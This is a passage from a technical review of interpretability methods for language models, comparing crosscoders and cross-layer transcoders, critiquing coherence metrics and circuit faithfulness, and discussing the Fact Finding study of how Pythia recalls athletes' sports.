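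The table compares four models. For probing, Demou and colleagues picked the single latent that best separated the classes in each of six text classification tasks, such as identifying a language or a topic. They report the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms; a perfect score is 100. They also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the tokens that most strongly activate each latent share a meaning or only a surface pattern, such as punctuation.

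| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error: standard crosscoder | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 3.29 |
| Squared error: factorised | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 2.03 |
| Squared error: factorised and masked | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 2.07 |
| Probing F1: single-layer SAEs | 65.7 | 65.0 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| Probing F1: standard crosscoder | 67.6 | 47.4 | 47.0 | 51.2 |
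| Probing F1: factorised | 78.3 | 74.3 | 78.4 | 81.9 |
| Probing F1: factorised and masked | 73.5 | 68.1 | 71.2 | 73.0 |
| Semantic latents: standard crosscoder | 160 | 128 | 399 | 405 |
| Semantic latents: factorised and masked | 2,045 | 1,324 | 1,195 | 3,319 |

The fmxcoder is clearly the better dictionary on these measures, although each result comes from a single training run. But the improvements don't rise with functional coherence. Factorisation alone produces all of the gain in reconstruction and the best probing scores, yet it leaves functional coherence at about 2. Adding masking raises functional coherence to about 4 but lowers the probing scores by 5 to 9 points. If latents were more useful because they drew on more layers, we would expect probing scores to improve along with functional coherence. We can't test this with the counts of semantic latents, because Demou and colleagues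 report them only for the version with both changes.

It isn't surprising that factorisation alone made no difference to functional coherence, because at this size it hardly restricts the latents. In Pythia-410M, a standard latent has 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 encoder weights, while an fmxcoder latent has its own 302 × 27 matrix of 8,154 adjustable numbers. It can still have almost any pattern of weights, including one that reads a single layer. Demou and colleagues also trained much smaller versions, with only 963 such numbers per latent. Without masking, functional coherence still stayed between 1.5 and 2.1.

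Masking a standard crosscoder didn't raise the score either, perhaps partly because a latent that reads only one layer is inactive whenever the mask hides that layer. An inactive latent receives no gradient, so it can't learn from those tokens to read a different layer. In an fmxcoder, the shared matrices keep changing as other latents train, so a latent could gain weights at new layers even while inactive.

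### The dictionary or the model?

A crosscoder can read a feature at one layer even if the model represents it at all eight. Suppose French persists, so that the stream contains (1, 0) after every layer. An encoder can detect French perfectly by reading along (1, 0) at only the last layer, or by reading an eighth of the feature at each layer. Both encoders need the same decoder vectors, because the crosscoder has to rebuild French at every layer. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but functional coherence is 1 in the first and 8 in the second.

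The same ambiguity arises if eight MLPs jointly compute the French feature and each writes an eighth of it. The residual stream then holds 1/8 of the feature after the first layer, 2/8 after the second and all of it after the last, so an encoder can again read everything it needs at the last layer.

| What the model does | Where the encoder reads | Norm coherence | Functional coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
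| One layer writes the feature and it persists | Last layer only | 8 | 1 |
| One layer writes the feature and it persists | All eight, with equal weights | 8 | 8 |
| Eight layers each write an eighth | Last layer only | 4.5 | 1 |
| Eight layers each write an eighth | All eight, with equal weights | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A functional coherence of 1 is therefore compatible with both persistence and joint computation. High norm coherence with low functional coherence, the pattern Demou and colleagues call a failure, is what we would expect from a persistent feature that the encoder reads once.

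In the fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, a latent that detects digits may be a feature that appears at many layers without depending on many. Its functional coherence is 1.0, so it reads essentially one layer, but its norm coherence is 5.8, so it helps to reconstruct the residual stream at most of the eight layers. A model can recognise a digit from the token alone, and that information probably stays in the stream. By contrast, a latent for US states and cities has a functional coherence of 6.9. Demou and colleagues suggest that latents that draw on many layers tend to detect concepts, while those that read one layer tend to detect surface patterns. But these two examples come from opposite ends of the range, and they don't show how many layers the model uses to compute either feature.

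An encoder may be able to read a persistent feature at one layer, but this defence of standard crosscoders faces a difficulty because nothing obvious in training would push the encoder to do so. The crosscoder adds up its readings before applying the ReLU, so the encoder vector at each layer receives an update proportional to the activation there. If French were equally strong at all eight layers, training should strengthen all eight readings about equally, so an average score near 2 needs another explanation. The feature might be easier to read at some layers because it is stronger there or because other features interfere with it less. Demou and colleagues' measure of sensitivity could also exaggerate the differences between layers.

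### The trouble with zeros

The residual stream is never all zeros in normal use. Its average activation is far from zero, and an encoder can learn to depend on it. Suppose French text contributes 0.5 to a latent's input at each of eight layers, for a total of 4. The average activation at the last layer contributes another 3, which the encoder's bias of −3 cancels, so the latent's activation on French text is 4.

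Zeroing any one of the first seven layers lowers the activation by 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. Zeroing the last layer also removes the constant contribution, so the activation falls by 3.5, or 87.5 per cent. The functional coherence is (7 × 0.125 + 0.875)/0.875 = 2, even though the latent reads French equally at every layer. If a researcher substituted each layer's average activation instead of zeros, all eight sensitivities would be about 12.5 per cent and the score would be close to 8. Nobody can tell from the published scores how often this happens, but repeating the measurement with average activations would take little compute.

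Zeroing also makes the improvement from masking hard to interpret, because masking trains the crosscoder on the same operation that the test later applies. An encoder that depends on one layer's average activation would do badly during masked training, so training would reduce that dependence. Its functional coherence could then rise even if it still detected the feature from the same layers.

Masking also rewards latents for reading many layers, however the model computes the feature. Take French again, at a constant strength of 1. A latent that reads one layer outputs 0 on the 5 per cent of tokens where the mask hides that layer, so its average squared error is 0.05 at each layer it rebuilds. A latent that reads an eighth of French at every layer outputs the fraction of layers that remain visible. Its average squared error is

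0.05² + (0.05 × 0.95)/8 ≈ 0.008,

about a sixth as much. Yet the model computed French once and passed it on. The rise in functional coherence under masking shows that the training method works as intended, but it is not independent evidence that the model's features depend on many layers.

### Shared features that look exclusive

Decoder norms can also make a feature seem absent where it is present. Minder, Dumas and colleagues explain in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* how this happened in the crosscoders mentioned earlier, which compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at a single middle layer and gave each latent one decoder vector per version.

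The penalty on the sum of decoder norms can make a shared concept look exclusive to the chat model in two ways. In complete shrinkage, the sharpening described earlier, the penalty sets a weak decoder vector to zero. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with different latents for the two models. Training does not favor a single shared latent over two exclusive ones, because if they have the same decoder norms and fire on the same tokens, the total penalty is the same.

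To detect these errors, they take a latent that seems exclusive to the chat model and ask how well it fits the base model's activations. If f is its activation and d its chat decoder vector, they find the number β that minimises

Σ |βfd − h|²,

where h is the base model's activation and the sum runs over tokens. They do the same with the chat model's activations and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To tell the two errors apart, they repeat the fit on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on the part it failed to reconstruct. Decoupling leaves traces of the concept in the reconstruction, and shrinkage leaves them in the error.

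By this test, most of the 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model were not. The crosscoder that limited the number of active latents instead of penalizing their norms did much better. Two active latents for one concept count twice toward that limit, so training favors merging them.

They also tested whether the norms identify latents that matter for the chat model's behaviour. They added selected latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the predictions with those of the original chat model. In the crosscoder without the norm penalty, adding the half of the latents that looked most exclusive to the chat model closed 50 per cent of the gap between the two sets of predictions near the start of a reply, while adding the other half closed 6 per cent. In the penalised crosscoder, the half that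 looked most exclusive did no better than the other half.

Decoupling could affect crosscoders over several layers in the same way. If a French feature persists through eight layers, one latent with a norm of 1 at each layer incurs a penalty of 8 times its activation. Two latents that each cover four of those layers incur the same total penalty, but each has a norm coherence of only 4. Lindsey and colleagues' original crosscoder used this penalty, so it could make persistent features appear to span fewer layers than they do. This effect can't explain Demou and colleagues' results, because their crosscoders had no norm penalty and their norms were spread widely.

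The fitting test also suggests a way to resolve the question about functional coherence. For each latent, a researcher could train a separate linear probe on each layer's activations to predict when the latent fires. If every probe predicts this about equally well, the information is available in every layer, and low functional coherence only reflects which layer the encoder happened to use. If only one or two probes can predict it, the model probably represents the feature only in those layers. Demou and colleagues don't report such a test.

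### Do the latents explain what the next layer does?

A crosscoder latent that spans many layers would be more convincing as a cross-layer feature if its contribution to the residual stream at one layer accounted for its contribution at the next. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) examines how far this is true by trying to use a crosscoder to prove that a model performs well. Such "compact proofs" rest on the idea that someone who understands a model should be able to prove a good bound on its error with much less computation than running it on every input.

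The proof works up through the model one layer at a time. Let F be the function that layer ℓ computes, x̂(ℓ) the crosscoder's reconstruction at that layer, and K a limit on how much the layer can magnify a difference in its input. Then

error at layer ℓ ≤ K × (error at layer ℓ − 1) + |F(x̂(ℓ − 1)) − x̂(ℓ)|.

The last term compares what the layer would compute from the crosscoder's reconstruction with the crosscoder's reconstruction one layer later. Part of this term comes from interactions between features. The proof could treat the latents separately if each MLP neuron responded to only one latent on a given token. But when several latents drive the same neuron, the ReLU acts on their sum, so their individual effects can't simply be added.

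Suppose five latents contribute 3, −2.5, 2, −1.5 and 1 to a neuron's input. The largest makes up 3/10 of the total, ignoring signs. On its own it would give the neuron an input of 3, but the five together give it 2. To measure the interaction, the researchers multiply each of the smaller contributions by the length of the neuron's output vector, scaled to the size of the stream.

They worked mainly with TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small four-layer model that writes children's stories. With a standard crosscoder, the largest latent's average share was 30 per cent. When they kept only the largest latent at each neuron and token in one of the middle layers, the model retained just 10 per cent of the performance that the full set of latents recovered. So even if a latent appears at every layer, the model doesn't process it separately from the others. Even with all its latents kept, the crosscoder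 explained later layers much worse, recovering over 90 per cent of the lost performance at the first MLP but only 13 per cent at the last. The researchers could prove a meaningful bound for a single MLP, but their bounds for the whole model were too loose to be useful.

Some of this mixing comes from the dictionary, because an unpenalised crosscoder makes the latents look more entangled than they have to be. When the researchers penalised every contribution except the largest, the largest latent's share rose from 30 to 60 per cent with essentially no loss of reconstruction. With a moderate penalty, the largest latent alone retained 63 per cent of the performance that the full set recovered, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty.

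The researchers also applied the same penalty to a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock). This model uses neurons that each combine a sine and a cosine, and it needs the information in both. Reconstruction error rose steeply when the penalty pushed the largest latent's share past 60 per cent, whereas in the story model the share could reach 92 per cent with an error only 25 per cent higher. The increase in reconstruction error when training forces a property on a dictionary can therefore be more informative about the model than whether an ordinary dictionary has that property.

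By this standard, masking provides some evidence about the model. In Pythia-410M, it roughly doubled functional coherence and barely changed the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder could draw on more layers and reconstruct about as accurately. We would expect this if much of the same information is available at several of the eight layers. But that information would be available there whether one MLP or several wrote it.

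## What changes when circuits are traced with features that write to many layers?

A circuit traced with a separate dictionary for each layer gets long because the same feature keeps reappearing in it. In the example by Lindsey and colleagues, three features become thirteen latents. To make this concrete, suppose the residual stream holds a feature for Denmark and a feature for capital cities after each of layers 1 to 5. The MLPs in layers 3 and 4 combine them into a feature for Copenhagen, which is present after layers 3, 4 and 5. A causal diagram of the thirteen latents from separate SAEs has fourteen arrows. Ten only connect a latent to its copy one layer later, and the other four show Denmark and capital cities causing Copenhagen, once at each of the two MLPs.

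If a latent could read at one layer and write to all later ones, the circuit could be drawn with just three latents and two arrows. A researcher could trace an effect in layer 10 directly to a feature first read in layer 1, without following a chain of copies. Lindsey and colleagues thought this might radically simplify circuits, but they warned that the resulting causal description "likely differs from that of the underlying model".

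Per-layer transcoders already remove some of the repetition. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained them to predict an MLP's output from its input, so a feature that only persists in the residual stream needs no new latent. In the example, only the Copenhagen feature would appear twice, because two MLPs write it.

Such repeated writing may be common. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so a feature must be written repeatedly to keep its share of the stream. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, observed this growth in an 18-layer research model at Anthropic and found that per-layer transcoders learn latents with the same function in many layers. They used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to address this duplication.

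### How a cross-layer transcoder works

Each CLT latent has one encoder vector, at the layer where it reads, and a decoder vector for that layer and every later one. If latent i reads the residual stream x(ℓ) at layer ℓ, its activation is

aᵢ = JumpReLU(eᵢ · x(ℓ)),

where JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The CLT predicts the output y(m) of the MLP in layer m as

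ŷ(m) = Σ aᵢ dᵢ(m),

where the sum runs over all latents that read at layer m or earlier. Training minimises

Σ |y(m) − ŷ(m)|² + λ Σ tanh(c |dᵢ| aᵢ).

Here |dᵢ| is the joint norm of the latent's decoder vectors, a norm that Lindsey and colleagues had decided against using for their crosscoders. Since tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the penalty approximately counts the active latents.

In the toy model where three MLPs write 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 of a French feature, a single cross-layer transcoder (CLT) latent can read at layer 1 and predict all three contributions, whereas per-layer transcoders need three latents.

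Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on the 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent and an average of 88 active latents per token. For Haiku, the error was 21.7 per cent, with an average of 235 active latents.

They then replaced every MLP with the CLT's predictions and left the attention layers unchanged. This replacement model chose the same most likely next token as the original 18-layer model half the time. The test was fairly demanding, because it used only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Small errors at one layer also change the input to the next, so they can compound.

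### From a prompt to an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model to explain what the original model does on a particular prompt. They run the original model once and fix its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the factors by which it rescales the stream. At every layer and token, they also add an error term, which is the part of the MLP's output that the CLT failed to predict. Because of these error terms, the local replacement model reproduces the original output exactly, however poor the CLT's predictions are.

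An attribution graph shows how the parts of this local model affect each other. Its nodes are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. With everything else fixed, the effect of one latent on the input of another is a simple product. If latent s reads at layer ℓ and latent t reads at a later layer k at the same token, the direct effect through the residual stream is

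aₛ × (dₛ(ℓ) + dₛ(ℓ + 1) + … + dₛ(k − 1)) · eₜ,

leaving out the fixed rescaling. Routes through attention heads add similar terms. The edges into a latent sum to its total input before the threshold.

In the French example, suppose the CLT latent has an activation of 1 and a later latent reads along French's direction. The edge between them has a weight of 0.6 if the later latent reads at layer 3, and 1 if it reads at layer 4. This single edge combines everything the MLPs have written so far, so it no longer shows how much each MLP wrote.

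The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output, which typically removes 90 per cent of the nodes and 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't show why a head attended where it did. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph for Haiku traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but omits the interesting part, that attention selected that token because "Aunt" came before it.

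### How much shorter do the graphs get?

Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs made with 10 million cross-layer transcoder (CLT) latents to graphs made with 10 million per-layer transcoder latents. In an example about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from something other than errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that can be traced back to the prompt. For a sentence from a patent document, completeness was 0.80 with the CLT and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, while the replacement score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

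The large difference in replacement score may come almost entirely from path length. If each step loses about a fifth of the influence to errors, a longer path loses more in total. Raising the completeness scores to the power of the path lengths gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the per-layer transcoders, close to the observed scores. This calculation is rough because the path lengths and scores come from different prompts, but it suggests that the CLT explains each step about as well as per-layer transcoders do and scores higher mainly because its paths have fewer steps. Leaving out steps would raise the score even if the model actually performs some of them.

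Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the model should answer "Denmark". The per-layer graph contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph replaces the whole path with latents that read at layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to follow. It also removes the risk that a per-layer dictionary lacks a latent in the middle of the chain, which would prevent a researcher from tracing the path any further back.

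In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph shows none of these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model has them, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

They tested faithfulness more directly by making the same perturbations to the original model and the local replacement model and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged considerably over further layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower after one layer, though in the largest dictionaries it then grew slightly faster. So the CLT did clearly better on the graph scores but had no clear advantage in imitating how the model responds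 to interventions.

### Skipping a step

The main objection to CLTs is that a latent that can write to every later layer can also skip steps that the model performs. Suppose the MLP in layer 1 writes a feature A for Copenhagen, layer 2 reads A and writes B for Denmark, and layer 3 reads B and writes C for the krone, the Danish currency. The features' directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Per-layer transcoders would represent this with three latents. A CLT can use one latent that reads Copenhagen at layer 1 and writes A to layer 1, B to layer 2 and C to layer 3.

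If Copenhagen always leads to Denmark and the krone in the training texts, both descriptions predict the MLP outputs perfectly, but training favours the single-latent shortcut because its penalty is much lower. If c × a = 2 for each latent, the three separate latents have a total penalty of 3 × tanh(2) = 2.89, in units of λ. The single latent has a joint norm of √3, so its penalty is tanh(2√3), or just under 1.

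The resulting graph has an arrow straight from Copenhagen to the krone and no node for Denmark. If a researcher deleted B from the original model's stream after layer 2, C would disappear. In the CLT, C doesn't depend on B, so it should stay. The shortcut could also give wrong predictions on unusual texts. If the original model didn't write Denmark because a text was about the village of Copenhagen in New York State, it wouldn't write the krone either. But the CLT's Copenhagen latent would still contribute both.

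Interventions with cross-layer transcoder (CLT) latents can fail to reveal that a latent skips a step in the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, in the original model, what a latent writes at layer 2 may cause what it writes at layer 3, so adding both would count the effect twice. They therefore fix the MLP outputs over a range of layers at values computed in advance, and let only the layers after that range respond. This avoids double counting, but no step inside the range can respond to the change, so the experiment can't show whether the latent skipped a step there.

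Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a forum post that also became an abstract at ICML, a machine learning conference, demonstrated the problem in a network whose circuit they had built by hand. It takes four inputs a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first MLP has four neurons,

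e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

and the second has one, which computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). If a differs from b, then e or f is 1, and the same goes for c, d and the other two neurons. The final neuron therefore outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 possible inputs, with enough pressure towards sparsity, reconstructed both MLPs perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents formed a lookup table. Four of them each activated for one of the four input combinations whose answer is yes, and wrote the final answer directly. The per-layer transcoder, which has to predict the second MLP's output from that MLP's actual input, learned the real second step.

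A lookup table grows quickly in larger problems. To check whether ten pairs all differ, the two-step network would need 21 neurons, but a table would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries for the positive cases. Only one entry is active at a time, so the sparsity penalty hardly discourages the table, but the dictionary may not have room for it. Lange and colleagues note that such shortcuts may be impossible in richer computations. We expect a CLT to skip steps mainly where early latents already predict the result well, as with Copenhagen and the krone.

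### Does it matter if the outputs agree?

One commenter on the post argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1. A simplified lookup table shows what could happen. Let its four latents compute

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3),

one for each combination of signs, and add up their outputs. This agrees with the hand-built network on all 16 training inputs. But for a = 2 and b = c = d = −1, the network's neuron e outputs 2 and its final answer is 1, while every latent in the table outputs 0.

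Lange replied that faithfulness requires more than agreement on new inputs. Two systems could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and still contain different circuits. Another commenter suggested that a one-step CLT might count as faithful here because a single MLP could solve the task. Lange disagreed because the aim is to find out how this network solves the task, and this network uses two steps. Lange's stricter standard is the relevant one for locating a computation, because two circuits can produce the same output on every input but compute it in different layers.

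The post's most promising remedy is to penalise the sum of a latent's decoder norms instead of the joint norm, so that writing to three layers is penalised three times as much as writing to one. A third commenter had tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and reported little change in how active latents were distributed over the layers. The tanh in the penalty may be the reason. In the Copenhagen example, summing the norms raises the shortcut's penalty only from tanh(2√3) = 0.998 to tanh(6) = 1.000, while the penalty for three separate latents is still almost three times as large, at 2.89.

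### Signs of skipping in language models

Lange and colleagues also looked for signs of the problem in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of their CLT often had more than three times as many active latents per token as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in an otherwise matched setup had about the same number at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of a CLT's influence on the output came from latents in the first two layers, while a per-layer transcoder's influence was spread almost evenly across layers.

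We would expect the same imbalance if later MLPs mostly amplified features that the first layers had written. A CLT is supposed to assign all of that amplification to the layer where the feature first appears. The imbalance shows that the CLT assigns much of the later activity to early latents, but not how much of that activity involved a separate step.

Lange and colleagues compared how per-layer transcoders and a CLT explain Gemma 2 2B's prediction of "sell" in the MIT licence, a standard software licence whose text includes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". With per-layer transcoders, they found two groups of latents that lead the model to predict "sell". One promotes forms of that word, and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs in general. The verb-list latents fired at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 control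 prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list latents in the CLT, whose graph makes the prediction look like pure memorisation.

The experiment is good evidence that the verb-list direction affects the model's output. It is weaker evidence that the CLT skipped a step, because the two dictionaries came from different projects and the CLT may have failed to learn this feature. Lange and colleagues also accept that the model may have memorised the licence, in which case the per-layer transcoder would be the misleading one.

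Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained one on a network that computes the absolute value of each element of its input separately. When one particular input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, made up about 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned a latent for this input that produced the whole output. The original network treats this input like any other, but using one active latent instead of three lowers the transcoder's sparsity penalty.

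The MIT licence probably appears word for word many times in training data, so a CLT could have learned to memorise it for the reason in Olah's example, whether or not its latents can write to several layers.

Olah argues that a per-layer transcoder can diverge only so far from the model because it has to match the model's true state after every step. He compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after each operation, which would probably make them the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder also has to match every MLP's output, but it doesn't have to compute each output from the state just before it, so it has more room to reach the same intermediate results with a different algorithm.

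Adding a penalty for mismatched Jacobians largely solved the problem in Olah's toy model. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. The memorising latent is detectable in the Jacobian because it makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs.

### Neuron-like latents in two open CLTs

If a CLT latent represents something one MLP computes, it might resemble a neuron in that MLP. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested this on the open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, at four reading layers in each. For every latent, it compared the encoder vector with the input directions of the neurons at that layer and computed the share of the latent's squared decoder norm that lay in later layers. Similarity to a neuron was negatively correlated with this share at every layer tested, with coefficients from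 −0.59 to −0.93. As noted earlier, the share was generally above 0.8 for latents that don't match a neuron and about 0.5 for a group of matching latents in the late layers.

A later-layer share of 0.8 is not necessarily high, because most of the layers a latent can write to come after the one it reads from. If a latent reads at layer ℓ of an L-layer model, counting from 0, and writes equally to every available layer, its later-layer share is (L − ℓ − 1)/(L − ℓ).

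| Model | Reading layer | Layers available | Later-layer share if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 | 26 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 14 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 16 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 12 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12 | 4 | 0.75 |

A latent with a share just above 0.8 has almost 0.2 of its squared norm at its own layer. At seven of the eight reading layers, that is about 1.6 to 5 times what an even spread would put there. So the figure for non-matching latents shows only that they write to many layers, not that they write disproportionately to later ones.

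The matching latents are different. At layer 18 of Gemma, a share of 0.5 means that half of the squared decoder norm is at the reading layer, whereas an even spread would put an eighth there. If the seven later decoder vectors are equally long, the one at the reading layer is about 2.6 times as long as each of them. At layer 12 of Llama, the reading layer also has half, compared with a quarter under an even spread.

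However, a neuron writes only to its own MLP's output, so an exact copy of one would have a later-layer share of 0. Even the most neuron-like latents in these CLTs therefore reproduce a good deal of what later MLPs write. They may be capturing amplification of the neuron's output or later steps that depend on it.

The researchers cautiously suggest that the CLTs' cross-layer connections are unfaithful to the model, partly based on results from per-layer transcoders. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Using only the neuron-like latents gave an equally good match, while using only the others gave about 0.05. The researchers didn't run this test on the CLTs, and they call that part of their work preliminary.

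Cross-layer superposition would also produce a negative correlation between how closely a latent matches a single neuron and how many layers it writes to, because the latent for a feature computed across layers should write to several layers and shouldn't match any one neuron. We would therefore expect this correlation whether the latents that write to many layers were artefacts or the features that CLTs were designed to find.

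### Where does the model compute the feature?

When a CLT latent reads from the residual stream at layer 1 and accurately predicts part of what the MLPs in layers 1 to 10 write, the stream at layer 1 must already contain enough information for that prediction. The same latent could fit equally well whether the MLPs each detect the feature in parallel, amplify what the first one wrote, or carry out successive steps of a longer circuit.

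The model may begin the computation later than the layer where the latent reads. For example, the identity of the token "Copenhagen" is available from the start, and it may stay in the residual stream until the MLP in layer 10 uses it to compute the currency. A CLT latent could recognise the token at layer 1 and write only to layer 10. The graph would then place the currency feature at layer 1, nine layers before the model computes it. A researcher can detect this by checking whether the latent writes anything at its own layer.

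A low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that a dictionary captures what matters for the model's predictions. On Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and passed their output through a trained linear map. This left much more of the MLP outputs unexplained than transcoders did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did.

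Lange and colleagues propose a test like the one described earlier for the toy model, which removes an earlier MLP's output from a later MLP's input. If the later MLP then stops writing its share, it may have been either amplifying the same feature or using an intermediate one. They suggest using direction to distinguish these cases, since an intermediate feature should have a different direction from the final one. But Lindsey and colleagues found that MLPs often write an existing feature again in a new direction, so a change of direction isn't enough to distinguish them. It would also help to check whether the supposed intermediate feature ever occurs without the earlier one, as Denmark does in a text about Aarhus.

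## Is there causal evidence that several layers compute one feature together?

An experiment can show that several layers compute a feature together only if it intervenes on the model or traces the computation through its weights, and also rules out that the computation happens in a single layer. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a similar principle. A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom of their scale, such as that the feature is present in the activations. Claims near the top explain the network's computation, and supporting them requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

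Deleting one layer's contribution can weaken a feature even if one layer only amplifies what another computed, so researchers also have to cut the connections between the layers. To show superposition, they also have to show that the neurons involved serve other features. No study of a language model seems to have done all of this, but several have tested parts of it.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

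*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to find such evidence, and one of the oldest. It studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. A first or last name alone usually isn't enough to identify the sport. The model has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan" to get basketball, and it shouldn't give the same answer for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan.

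The team at Google DeepMind chose 1,500 players of baseball, basketball and American football for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent. They removed as much of the model as they could without losing the answer, and found that one attention head in layer 16 reads the sport from the last token of the name. When they replaced everything from that point on with a linear readout built from the head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 per cent. The same readout was about 90 per cent accurate when applied after layer 6. When they also dropped the text before the name and replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages, the readout after layer 6 was still 85 per cent accurate.

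For two-token names, this left a very small network in which the five MLPs in layers 2 to 6 map the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector to a sport. The network is a good test case because the feature is known in advance and a later part of the model clearly uses it.

The simplest hypothesis was close to the parallel form of cross-layer superposition. Each relevant neuron, in any of the five layers, would detect certain full names directly from the two name vectors and write the facts about those people into the stream, so no MLP would depend on another's output. The Google DeepMind team tested this on each pair of MLPs by replacing what the later one received from the earlier one with an average, while leaving the earlier one's own contribution to the final answer unchanged. Predictions became significantly worse, especially when the earlier MLP was in layer 2, so the five layers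 don't simply work in parallel.

As the researchers point out, this result could occur even if layer 2 does none of the lookup. Suppose the layer-2 MLP only doubles the surname vector, whatever the name. Later neurons would adapt to the doubled vector during training, so cutting the connection would disrupt them.

Another experiment makes this less likely. If a neuron combines the two names, it should respond to Michael Jordan more than we would predict from its responses to other Michaels and other Jordans. The researchers measured this as

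response to Michael Jordan − response to other Michaels − response to other Jordans + response to everyone else.

For a neuron that only adds up evidence from the two names, the result is zero. Suppose the four average responses are 4, 1, 1 and 0, which gives 2. If the same sum for the neuron's input, before its activation function, is already 1.5, then earlier layers did three quarters of the combining and the neuron did the rest. Among the neurons that feed the layer-16 head directly, the median neuron did about 23 per cent of the combining itself, so most of it had happened in earlier layers.

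One neuron in layer 5 shows how hard it can be to separate amplification from new computation. It responds to baseball players, and a randomly chosen baseball player has an 89 per cent chance of activating it more strongly than a randomly chosen athlete from another sport. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Its input and output weights have a cosine of 0.456, so it partly strengthens a baseball signal already in the residual stream. But removing that direction and two related ones from its input weights only lowered the 89 per cent to 83, so the neuron evidently adds information of its own too. It also fires on apparently unrelated text, such as "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links", so it probably isn't a dedicated baseball neuron.

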